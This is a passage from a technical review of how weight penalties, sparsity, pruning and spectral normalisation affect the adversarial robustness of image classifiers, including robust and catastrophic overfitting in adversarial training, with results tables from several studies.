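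For a larger fully connected network on CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues used group lasso to empty whole rows, and they lowered the rank by writing each matrix as a product of two thinner ones. They again fixed the Frobenius norms. For ResNet-18, they used ordinary weight decay and a version of group lasso that ignores scale,

$$\frac{\sum_r\lVert W_r\rVert_2}{\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $W_r$ is a row, or a filter in a convolutional layer. The main attack was AutoPGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255 or an $L_2$ budget of 0.125. Robust accuracy fell in both networks as rows emptied or rank dropped. It also fell as a fraction of clean accuracy, so the networks weren't simply getting worse at everything. VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and a wide residual network on house numbers gave similar results. The two residual networks gained slightly at the weakest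 row-sparsity settings, and VGG16 did not.

The same thing happened in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Barsbey and colleagues took two models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them with group lasso, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on images of house numbers.

| Group lasso strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
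| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin is the more convincing case, because its clean accuracy barely changed while its accuracy under attack fell by 30 points. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, also became less robust after fine-tuning with a sparsity penalty, even though the test used ImageNet classes and the fine-tuning used captioned photographs.

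Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the pattern, which also appeared when Barsbey and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with FGSM, the gradient-free Square Attack and the full AutoAttack. It persisted in adversarially trained networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. When they froze a row-sparse network trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted a new last layer for CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier was also less robust.

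### One perturbation for every image

An ordinary attack computes a new change for each image, while a universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors when added to many images. If a few strong directions in the weights make a network fragile, one pattern that follows those directions should cause errors on many images.

Barsbey and colleagues tested this with two series of fully connected networks. In the first, they fixed the Frobenius norms and increased row sparsity. In the second, they used no sparsity penalty and fixed the norms at larger and larger values. Both series became less robust to ordinary attacks, but only the row-sparse networks also became more vulnerable to universal perturbations computed with a version of FGSM. ResNet-18 behaved the same way. Large weights and concentrated weights therefore seem to be separate weaknesses.

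These networks have no biases, so rescaling their weights changes no prediction. In the second series, the larger norm must therefore have affected the result through the loss during training, as weak weight decay does in a linear classifier.

Barsbey and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They trained ResNet-18 networks against either universal perturbations or ordinary FGSM images. The networks trained against universal perturbations had much more even norms among their dominant filters. This supports the proposed mechanism better than the first test alone, because it shows that defending against universal perturbations makes the weights less concentrated.

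### The tug-of-war in ordinary group lasso

Ordinary group lasso both shrinks the weights and empties rows, and these changes have opposing effects on the largest row sum. In the earlier 4 by 4 examples, moving from the matrix with ½ along the diagonal to the one with a single row of ½s halves the group lasso penalty, from 2 to 1, but quadruples the largest row sum. All the weights would then have to shrink to a quarter of their size to undo that increase.

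When Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with ordinary group lasso, robustness rose a little at the weakest penalties and then fell as the penalty grew. They interpret this as shrinking the weights helping at first, until the harm from concentrating them outweighed the benefit. Raising the initial learning rate without any sparsity penalty had a similar effect. Robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks improved until the learning rate began to concentrate the weights in a few rows.

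An L1 penalty can undo some of the damage because it also removes weights within each row. Replacing the single row of ½s with a single weight of 1 halves both the L1 norm and the largest row sum, but leaves the Frobenius norm and the group lasso penalty unchanged. The largest stretch, which matters for $L_2$ attacks, stays at 1. This agrees with a test on small MNIST networks, where adding an L1 penalty made up for the harm from row sparsity under $L_\infty$ attacks but did not reduce the harm from low rank under $L_2$ attacks.

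### Pruned networks under AutoAttack

Adversarial pruning methods choose which weights to remove by measuring the loss on attacked images. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) found limitations in how earlier papers tested these methods and built a common benchmark. According to Barsbey and colleagues, adversarial pruning performs only marginally better on such benchmarks than simpler pruning based on the weights themselves.

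*S2AP* gives AutoAttack results for two of the methods, HARP and HYDRA, at several sparsity levels. All the networks had adversarial training before and after pruning. The first four rows are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Network and method | Dense | 80% removed | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 49.4% | 48.9% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 49.4% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 43.0% | 36.1% |
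| VGG16, HARP | 45.1% | 45.2% | 45.5% | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| WRN-28-4, HARP | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50.6% | 44.7% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, HARP | 36.8% | 33.0% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 12.9% |

HARP removed 95% of the individual weights from the CIFAR-10 networks with almost no change in robust accuracy. On ImageNet, the network had already lost 3.8 points of robust accuracy at 80% sparsity, although its clean accuracy rose slightly. A harder task probably requires more of the network's weights. The ImageNet network's fine-tuning was also shorter and used less compute, which may account for part of the loss.

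Piras and colleagues improved both methods by making the selection of weights less sensitive to small changes in their importance scores. This brought the ResNet-18 with 90% sparsity to 50.3%, about a point above the dense network. Since the pruned network also trained for many more epochs, the extra point isn't evidence that sparsity helps.

Removing whole channels did surprisingly little harm. A ResNet-18 that HARP had reduced to a quarter of the original computation scored 49.6%, and one reduced to a fifteenth scored 48.3%. The corresponding scores for HYDRA were 49.3% and 38.7%. HARP's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that row sparsity always makes a network fragile. Barsbey and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, based on measuring the largest row sums in networks pruned with HARP and with grouped kernel pruning. Both methods kept these sums lower than simpler pruning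 did, although neither was designed to. Grouped kernel pruning uses no adversarial training, so adversarial training can't be the only cause of the lower sums. Emptying rows may therefore be harmless if the remaining rows don't grow too large.

Whether row sparsity helps robustness also depends on which networks are compared. Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with and without a penalty that encourages row sparsity. The row-sparse network never matched the robustness of the unpruned network trained without the penalty, but after heavy pruning it was considerably more robust than that network pruned to the same size. Someone who needs a small network may therefore want row sparsity, even though the result is less robust than a large network.

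### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | What becomes sparse | Total norm | Attacks | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Single weights | Free to change | FGSM, $L_2$ DeepFool | Rises, then falls |
| Langenberg and colleagues | Single weights and rank | Penalised | FGSM, PGD | Rises |
| Sazdar and colleagues | Single weights | Falls | FGSM, PGD | Higher at 80% |
| Barsbey and colleagues, ordinary group lasso | Rows | Penalised | AutoPGD | Rises slightly, then falls |
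| Barsbey and colleagues, main tests | Rows or rank | Mostly fixed or controlled | AutoPGD and others | Falls |
| Piras and colleagues | Single weights or channels | Free to change | AutoAttack | Level, then falls |

The experiments that favour sparsity mostly removed single weights and let the total norm fall. The clearest results against it came from emptying rows or lowering the rank without that shrinkage. Comparing the papers can't fully separate the effect of the structure from that of the shrinkage, and none of them tests every combination. The closest comparison is between the nuclear-norm experiments on small MNIST networks. Langenberg and colleagues let the weights shrink and robustness improved, whereas Barsbey and colleagues restored the Frobenius norm after every step and robustness fell. The networks and attacks differed too, but this suggests that the shrinkage, rather than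 the low rank, produced the earlier gain.

The amount of sparsity matters in nearly every case, but no single threshold applies to all networks. LeNet-5 was still becoming more robust with 97.5% of its units inactive, while the ImageNet network was already losing robustness with 80% of its weights removed.

The number of attack steps seems to matter less. Where researchers used single-step and iterative attacks with the same norm, sparsity either raised robust accuracy under both or lowered it under both. The results clearly differed only for the pruned LeNet-300-100, where the two attacks used different norms. Liu and colleagues' explanation, that sparsity protects against PGD while something else protects against FGSM, therefore has little support outside their own experiment.

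## Weight penalties combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes networks far more robust than any weight penalty does by itself, but adding a penalty can increase robustness further. In networks trained on PGD images, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.0005 has increased accuracy under AutoAttack by almost six percentage points, partly because decay limits overfitting to the attacked training images. Networks trained on FGSM images can suddenly lose all their resistance to iterative attacks, and an L2 penalty did not prevent this in the one direct test.

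### Robust overfitting

Standard training can usually continue until a network fits every training image without making it worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that prolonged PGD training, by contrast, can make a network less robust to attacks on new images. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on attacked test images rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

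| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Best accuracy under PGD during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not help. They spread the decline over more epochs and lowered the peak. Making the network smaller did not help either. Wider networks also overfitted, but they were generally more robust, both at their best and at the end of training, so the problem isn't simply that the network has too many weights.

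Early stopping was the most effective remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, this version reached 53.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD, almost matching the 53.3% of the version that did best on the test images. They then tried L1 and L2 penalties and three ways of varying or enlarging the training data, each at its best setting.

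| Method | Accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| L2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (hides a patch of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

The network with the L2 penalty was as robust at its peak as the one with early stopping, but its robustness then dropped by 8.8 points. The L1 penalty halved that drop but lowered the peak by about two points. The paper's text describes L2 as the better penalty, although its own table shows the L1 network ahead at the end. Stronger penalties could remove the overfitting completely, but only by preventing the network from fitting the training images properly.

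These results provide little evidence about the effect of small adjustments to weight decay, because Rice and colleagues increased the L2 coefficient in tenfold steps from 0.0005, which was already the highest of the three values in common use.

### Small changes in the decay coefficient

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined the range below that in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They surveyed 21 earlier papers on adversarial training and found that four used a decay coefficient of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Hardly anyone had treated the choice as important. Pang and colleagues then trained two wide residual networks with PGD on CIFAR-10, changing only the coefficient, and tested them at a budget of 8/255.

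| Network | Weight decay | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
| | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, so someone tuning weight decay on clean images would have had no reason to prefer the most robust setting. With standard training, by contrast, Liang and Huang found that strong decay raised clean accuracy and reduced robustness. However, their strong setting was 0.01, twenty times the highest value here.

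In the smaller network, raising the weight penalty from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. About a fifth of the apparent improvement disappeared under AutoAttack, but most of it was real. Pang and colleagues did not report FGSM results, so the gap between single-step and iterative attacks is unknown.

The effect was large enough to distort comparisons between defences. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, adds a loss term that keeps predictions for clean and attacked images similar. Its original code used a weight decay of 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues raised this to 0.0005 in the larger network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.6% to 54.4%, and retrained TRADES models overtook the best entries on the AutoAttack leaderboard of the time. A new method could easily have looked better than TRADES just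 because it was trained with a higher weight decay.

Overfitting explains some of this. With less decay, the networks learned faster at first but began to overfit sooner. It probably doesn't explain everything, because Pang and colleagues reported each network at its best point in training, before most of the decline. They also tried cutting the learning rate earlier, before the weakly decayed networks had overfitted, and 0.0005 still gave the most robust network. In plots of a few slices through the input space, the decision boundary lay further from the images when decay was stronger.

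Decay matters a lot in these networks, even though batch normalisation cancels the effect of smaller weights on the output. Smaller weights still affect training. If a layer's weight vector is half as long, the gradient with respect to it doubles, so a step at the same learning rate is twice as long and turns the vector about four times as far. By keeping the weights small, decay keeps the steps large relative to the weights, which may make it harder for the network to settle on a solution that fits the quirks of individual images. Pang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the slower learning with more decay.

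The best coefficient also depends on the rest of the set-up. With tanh and some other activation functions in place of ReLU, a decay of 0.0005 did much worse than 0.00005. A ResNet-18 trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001 had 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.5% for gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.1. Common software multiplies AdamW's decay coefficient by the learning rate, so if the coefficient was the same in both runs, AdamW's decay shrank the weights by at most a thousandth as much per step. That could explain some of the difference, although plain Adam also did poorly.

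### Adjusting the decay during training

A fixed coefficient has to suit the whole of training, although the gradient of the loss changes a lot along the way. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, recompute the coefficient at every step:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L(\theta_t)\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta_t\rVert_2},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\big(\nabla L(\theta_t)+\lambda_t\theta_t\big).$$

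Here $L$ is the loss on the attacked images, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_{\text{awd}}$ is a constant, typically about 0.022. With that value, the decay part of each step is 2.2% as long as the loss part. If the weights have a norm of 50 and the gradient has a norm of 1, the coefficient is 0.00044, and if the gradient's norm rises to 4, the coefficient rises to 0.00176. In practice, Ghiasi and colleagues smooth the coefficient slightly by mixing in a tenth of its previous value.

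Ordinary decay weakens as the weights shrink, but the strength of adaptive decay depends only on the gradient, so adaptive decay can make the weights much smaller. It also fades when the network has fitted its training images and the gradient is close to zero, while ordinary decay continues.

Ghiasi and colleagues trained networks with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack. They held out a tenth of the training images for early stopping, so the baseline already included the remedy Rice and colleagues recommend. They also searched for the best fixed coefficient on each dataset, trying up to twice as many values as for the adaptive rule.

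| Dataset and network | Decay | Weight norm | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | Fixed | 51.32 | 60.15% | 22.53% |
| | Adaptive | 13.41 | 61.39% | 27.15% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Fixed | 22.69 | 58.04% | 21.94% |
| | Adaptive | 12.89 | 58.46% | 24.98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Fixed | 24.50 | 59.06% | 22.30% |
| | Adaptive | 13.87 | 60.60% | 26.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Fixed | 35.58 | 84.31% | 45.19% |
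| | Adaptive | 7.11 | 87.08% | 50.03% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Fixed | 102.11 | 92.04% | 44.16% |
| | Adaptive | 5.39 | 93.04% | 47.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Fixed | 14.39 | 83.96% | 78.73% |
| | Adaptive | 9.05 | 85.42% | 79.24% |
| Flowers, ResNet-18 | Fixed | 19.94 | 90.98% | 32.35% |
| | Adaptive | 13.87 | 90.39% | 39.22% |

Every network became more robust, and all but one also became more accurate on clean images. The gain in robustness did not track the reduction in the norm. On SVHN, the norm fell by a factor of 19 and robust accuracy rose by 2.9 points, while on the Flowers dataset, the norm fell by less than a third and robust accuracy rose by 6.9 points. This fits the argument about batch normalisation that the length of the weights matters less than what happens during training.

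The gain also persisted under different attacks. In a second set of CIFAR-10 runs, adaptive decay added 4.4 points under PGD with either 20 or 100 steps, 3.8 under the gradient-free Square Attack and 4.9 under the full AutoAttack. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

The training losses on CIFAR-100 may explain why adaptive decay helped. For both wide residual networks, Ghiasi and colleagues report the sum of the ordinary loss and the fixed-decay penalty, which is 0.67 with fixed decay and 1.51 with adaptive decay. Subtracting the penalty, $0.0005\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2/2$, leaves a loss on attacked training images of about 0.01 with fixed decay and 1.47 with adaptive decay. The fixed-decay network had therefore practically memorised its attacked training images, while the adaptive one had not. On CIFAR-10, the same subtraction gives about 0.02 and 0.06, so the adaptive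 network fitted its training images almost as closely as the fixed-decay network did, with a weight norm a fifth as large.

The length of training greatly affected the comparison. The table shows the accuracy of WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack, using the best fixed coefficient for each case.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, fixed | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
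| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 23.4% | 26.7% |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 26.4% |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% | 22.3% | 26.4% |

With 50 epochs of training, adaptive decay added only 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Its advantage grew as the networks with fixed decay had more time to overfit. A quicker form of adversarial training on ImageNet did not lead to overfitting, and the best results there were 26.7% with fixed decay and 26.8% with adaptive decay. So adaptive decay seems to help mainly by reducing robust overfitting, which a shorter schedule can also partly do.

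The baseline on CIFAR-10 was rather weak, too. With an ordinary coefficient of 0.0005, Pang and colleagues had reached 52.2% under AutoAttack, higher than either network in the 200-epoch comparison. Their network was somewhat deeper, trained on all the images, and stopped soon after a sharp cut in the learning rate, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, their result makes it doubtful that adaptive decay would add five points with a well-tuned schedule.

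Ghiasi and colleagues also combined their rule with ASAM, an optimiser that favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. On CIFAR-100, this combination reached 29.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 29.8% that was the best result in 2023 for WRN-28-10 without extra data. ASAM with a fixed decay of 0.0005 reached only 22.6%, but retuning the decay to 0.0028 raised that to 26.4%, so more than half of the difference came from a poor choice of fixed coefficient. On CIFAR-10, a slightly deeper network trained with ASAM and adaptive decay reached 54.0%, about the same as the best of the eight published methods in the 2023 comparison.

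### Spectral normalisation

An L2 penalty affects a layer's largest stretch only indirectly. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, limited it directly by replacing each weight matrix with

$$W_{\text{SN}}=\frac{W}{\max\big(1,\ \sigma_{\max}(W)/\beta\big)} .$$

If the spectral norm exceeds the cap $\beta$, the whole matrix is scaled down until its norm equals $\beta$; otherwise it stays the same. For convolutional layers, they computed the norm of the full operation, not just of the filter weights. When they instead used an earlier method that normalises only the filters, with a cap of 1.6, the true norms of the two convolutional layers were 7.7 and 7.5, and accuracy on attacked validation images was 55%, compared with 60% using the full operation's norm.

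They trained networks on images attacked with either FGM, a single-step attack like FGSM, or 15 steps of PGM, an iterative attack like PGD. The $L_2$ budget was 5% of the average $L_2$ norm of an image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under the same attack as in training.

| Network | Attack | Without spectral normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | FGM, $L_2$ | 54% | 63% |
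| | PGM, $L_2$ | 50% | 62% |
| | FGM, $L_\infty$ | 51% | 56% |
| | PGM, $L_\infty$ | 44% | 54% |
| Inception | PGM, $L_2$ | 53% | 58% |
| | PGM, $L_\infty$ | 48% | 56% |
| ResNet | PGM, $L_2$ | 49% | 55% |
| | PGM, $L_\infty$ | 44% | 53% |
| Two hidden layers | FGM, $L_2$ | 36% | 49% |
| | PGM, $L_2$ | 35% | 48% |

In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the gains were larger under PGM than under FGM. Each of these networks faced the attack it had trained on, so the FGM rows do not show whether the FGM-trained networks would also have resisted PGM. The PGM rows are better evidence that the method helps against iterative attacks. Separate plots for AlexNet showed that spectral normalisation improved resistance to both attacks even without adversarial training, though by less than adversarial training did. On MNIST, where most networks were already at 96% or 97% under attack, spectral normalisation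 often made no difference.

The improvement again came from less overfitting. Without normalisation, AlexNet correctly classified 99% of its PGM-attacked training images and 50% of the attacked test images. With normalisation, it correctly classified 92% and 62%.

These baselines had no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation, which makes the gains look larger than they would in a normal network. Farnia and colleagues compared the methods for AlexNet under PGM training. Accuracy on attacked validation images was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with a weight decay of 0.0005 and 60% with spectral normalisation. Weight decay therefore achieved more than half of the improvement that spectral normalisation did. It might have achieved more with tuning, since they tried only one coefficient but chose $\beta$ from four to six values.

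Their theory offers a reason why small spectral norms might matter more as the number of attack steps grows. They derived upper bounds on how much worse a network does on attacked test images than on attacked training images. For PGM with $r$ steps, the bound contains the sum

$$1+q+q^2+\cdots+q^{\,r-1},\qquad q=\frac{2\alpha\bar L}{\kappa},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the attacker's step size, $\kappa$ is the smallest length of the input gradient, and $\bar L$ is an upper bound on how quickly that gradient changes. The last quantity is made up of products of the layers' spectral norms. If $q$ is 0.5, the sum stays below 2 however many steps the attacker takes. If $q$ is 2, it reaches 32,767 after 15 steps. A cap on the spectral norms can therefore keep the bound for iterative attacks close to the bound for single-step attacks. But products of spectral norms greatly overestimate what real networks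 do, and the theorem applies only to smooth activation functions, so this is a motivation for the method more than an explanation of the results.

Some penalties add little to PGD training. WEISSI, for example, was only about one point better than weight decay on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a small budget.

### A small network with and without decay

Galloway and colleagues present weight decay as an alternative to adversarial training, but they used both on their four-layer CIFAR-10 network. They trained the network for 50 epochs on clean images, then for another 200 on images attacked with seven steps of PGD at a budget of 8. One copy had an L2 coefficient of 0.001 and the other had no decay. Comparing the copies therefore shows the effect of adding decay to PGD training, but not the effect of decay alone.

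Under a 20-step PGD attack, the copy trained with weight decay was usually three to six percentage points more accurate at perturbation budgets below 16, and the largest difference was 6.8 points at a budget of 5. Above 16, the copy without decay did better, but accuracy there had dropped to around 15%. Pang and colleagues found a gain of similar size in a very different network. The network tested here had no batch normalisation or biases, so smaller weights shrank its logits directly.

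PGD did only slightly better than FGSM against the copy with weight decay, but the small gap can't be attributed to the decay because there are no FGSM results for the other copy. Both copies were also trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Pang and colleagues warn that label smoothing can mask gradients.

Decay also drove some first-layer filters to zero and made the rest smoother. It made the network better at handling images in which Galloway and colleagues had swapped pixels at random, a change that PGD training does not prepare a network for. With 26% of the pixels swapped, the small network with decay was 63.1% accurate, compared with 31.7% for the much larger PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues.

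### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD training is slow because each step requires several extra gradient computations. Single-step training requires only one, but it can end in catastrophic overfitting, a collapse in accuracy against iterative attacks on training images as well as new ones. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting, a gradual loss of accuracy on new attacked images that also occurs in single-step training.

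In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from random starting points, at a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

| | Clean | FGSM | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse, at its best | 54.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% | 12.6% |
| End of training | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

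Someone who tested only with FGSM would have thought the network had become more than twice as robust. But the attack gap, measured against ten-step PGD, rose from 8.3 to 76.6 points.

The collapse is possible because FGSM checks only one altered version of each image. It happens roughly as follows:

1. Early in training, the gradient at the image is a reasonable guide to the loss across the whole budget, so FGSM finds images that really are hard, and training on them makes the network more robust in general.
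2. Training then lowers the loss at the exact points where FGSM lands. The network can do this by becoming more robust, or by bending the loss so that FGSM lands somewhere harmless.
3. Once the bending starts, FGSM images become easy. They no longer reveal the network's mistakes, so nothing in the training loss discourages further bending.
4. Accuracy on clean and FGSM images rises, while adversarial images elsewhere in the budget go unnoticed.

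A one-dimensional example shows what the bending looks like. Let $s$ be the fraction of the budget that the attacker has used along the FGSM direction, and suppose that the margin of the correct class is

$$m(s)=0.5-3.2\,s(1-s).$$

At the original image, the margin is 0.5 and its gradient along this direction is negative. FGSM jumps to $s=1$, where the margin is 0.5 again. An attack with steps of a quarter of the budget stops at $s=0.5$, where the margin is −0.3 and the prediction is wrong. PGD training would have included that perturbed image and corrected the mistake.

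Zhao and colleagues think that the network also learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation. FGSM uses that label to compute the perturbation, which can therefore contain a faint pattern that depends on the class. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone plants in a network by adding a small mark, or trigger, to some of its training images. A result from one of their CIFAR-100 networks fits this idea well. After the collapse, the network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean test images (47.4% versus 39.4%).

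They tested the idea by tracking the average perturbation for each class and penalising perturbations that resembled it. With this penalty, the ResNet-18 did not collapse, and ended training with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. This is reasonable evidence that class-specific patterns are involved in the collapse, though it doesn't show that they start it.

### Repairs that act on the gradients

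Random starting points were one of the first fixes for single-step adversarial training. The attacker starts from a random point, as in PGD, but takes only one step before clipping. If the starting offsets are uniform and the step size equals the perturbation budget, about half of the pixels reach the limit and the rest land between their original value and the limit. The network therefore trains on points inside the budget as well as at its corners, which makes it harder for the network to curve the loss surface around those points.

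Random starts can work at the usual budget of 8/255. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with them for 15 epochs and measured 43.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with a weight decay of 0.0002 and 44.1% with 0.0005. The same change added 3.5 points with PGD training. A probable reason for the smaller gain is that 15 epochs leave little time for robust overfitting. At 16/255, however, random starts failed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

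Gradient alignment, or GradAlign, targets the bending itself. It adds a multiple of

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\ \nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)$$

to the loss, where $\ell$ is the loss for one image, $\eta$ is a random change within the budget and the cosine is that of the angle between the two gradients. The term is zero if the gradients point the same way and one if they are at right angles. Keeping it small makes a single step a better approximation to many steps. The local linearity penalty from Qin and colleagues has the same purpose, but it targets the worst point within the budget instead of a random one.

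Other repairs change the attack or constrain the network's outputs. ZeroGrad sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero before taking the sign, since their signs are the most likely to flip a short distance from the image. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. FGSM-MEP starts each attack from an average of the image's perturbations in earlier epochs and also penalises changes in the outputs. Zhao and colleagues compared these methods at 16/255, along with their own penalty on outlying weights. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

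| Single-step training method | Clean | FGSM | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Attack gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.6 |
| GradAlign | 70.9% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.6% | 44.9% | 16.8% | 10.9% | 28.1 |
| NuAT | 75.3% | 45.3% | 23.4% | 18.1% | 21.9 |
| Random start, outlier penalty | 74.8% | 46.8% | 22.7% | 15.7% | 24.1 |
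| FGSM-MEP | 82.4% | 71.2% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 68.1 |
| FGSM-MEP, outlier penalty | 65.3% | 46.2% | 32.7% | 22.2% | 13.5 |

GradAlign also collapsed, but it had first reached 17.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, so early stopping would have saved a usable network. None of the methods closed the gap completely. Even the stable networks were much less accurate under 50 steps of PGD than under FGSM, so avoiding collapse is not enough to match PGD training.

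Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair networks after the collapse. One epoch of training on clean images often restored resistance to PGD, but the collapse tended to come back when single-step training continued.

### Outlying weights

The penalty in the table came from an observation about the weights of collapsed networks. In each convolutional layer, Zhao and colleagues compared the individual weights with the layer's average absolute weight, $\bar w_l$. Collapsed networks had a few weights that were very far from this average, and stable networks did not. Their penalty targets those weights:

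$$\sum_l\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+10^{-5}}-10\right)|w-\bar w_l| .$$

The exponential makes the penalty act far more strongly on large weights. The exponential factor is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001, for a positive weight twice the average, and 1 for a weight eleven times the average. If the average is treated as fixed, the penalty pulls about 45,000 times as hard on the second weight as on the first, compared with 5.5 times as hard for an L2 penalty.

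With this penalty, none of the three runs collapsed, whether training used random starts or FGSM-MEP. Zhao and colleagues then tried two simpler methods instead, again with three runs each. With an L2 penalty, the network still lost its robustness late in training. Clipping outlying weights to a limit helped somewhat, but training became unstable and could collapse again at any time. Even when training didn't collapse, the network was slightly less robust.

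The failure of the L2 penalty makes sense, because shrinking all the weights does not remove outliers. Suppose that a layer has weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9, so the largest is three times the average. If weight decay shrinks everything by 10%, the weights become 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 8.1, and the ratio is the same. Decay can change the ratio only indirectly, through the balance between the penalty and the loss. If a large weight reduces the loss a lot, it can stay large while the others shrink. With batch normalisation, uniform shrinkage also leaves the network's predictions unchanged, so any shortcut the large weights have created remains.

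Increasing the L2 coefficient enough to pull down an outlier would also severely shrink the ordinary weights that the network needs to recognise images. Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem with their own penalty, which made the network less robust when they applied it to ordinary weights as well as outliers.

Clipping acts on outlier weights only after they have grown. It doesn't change the training loss, so the next gradient step can push the same weight back to the limit or spread the shortcut over several weights just below it. A penalty changes the gradient, which discourages the network from learning the shortcut. This distinction resembles the one in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, where concentrating a layer's weight in a few rows made networks fragile even though the layer's total norm stayed fixed.

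The evidence that outliers cause the collapse is still limited. The comparison with L2 and clipping used one kind of network on one dataset, and a different L2 coefficient might have done better. NuAT avoided the collapse without constraining the weights, and was more robust under AutoAttack than training with the outlier penalty and random starts.

A related experiment also shows that networks can learn shortcuts without outlying weights. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on images with a faint pattern added for each class. An ordinary network learned the patterns and was only 10% accurate on clean images. With patterns of up to 6/255, the outlier penalty raised this accuracy to 86.5%. With patterns of up to 8/255, the penalty raised it to only 46.6%, while adversarial training reached 86.3%. The researchers suggest that networks can easily link a stronger pattern to its class without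 unusually large weights, so the penalty has none to reduce.

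## Whether the effects hold across architectures

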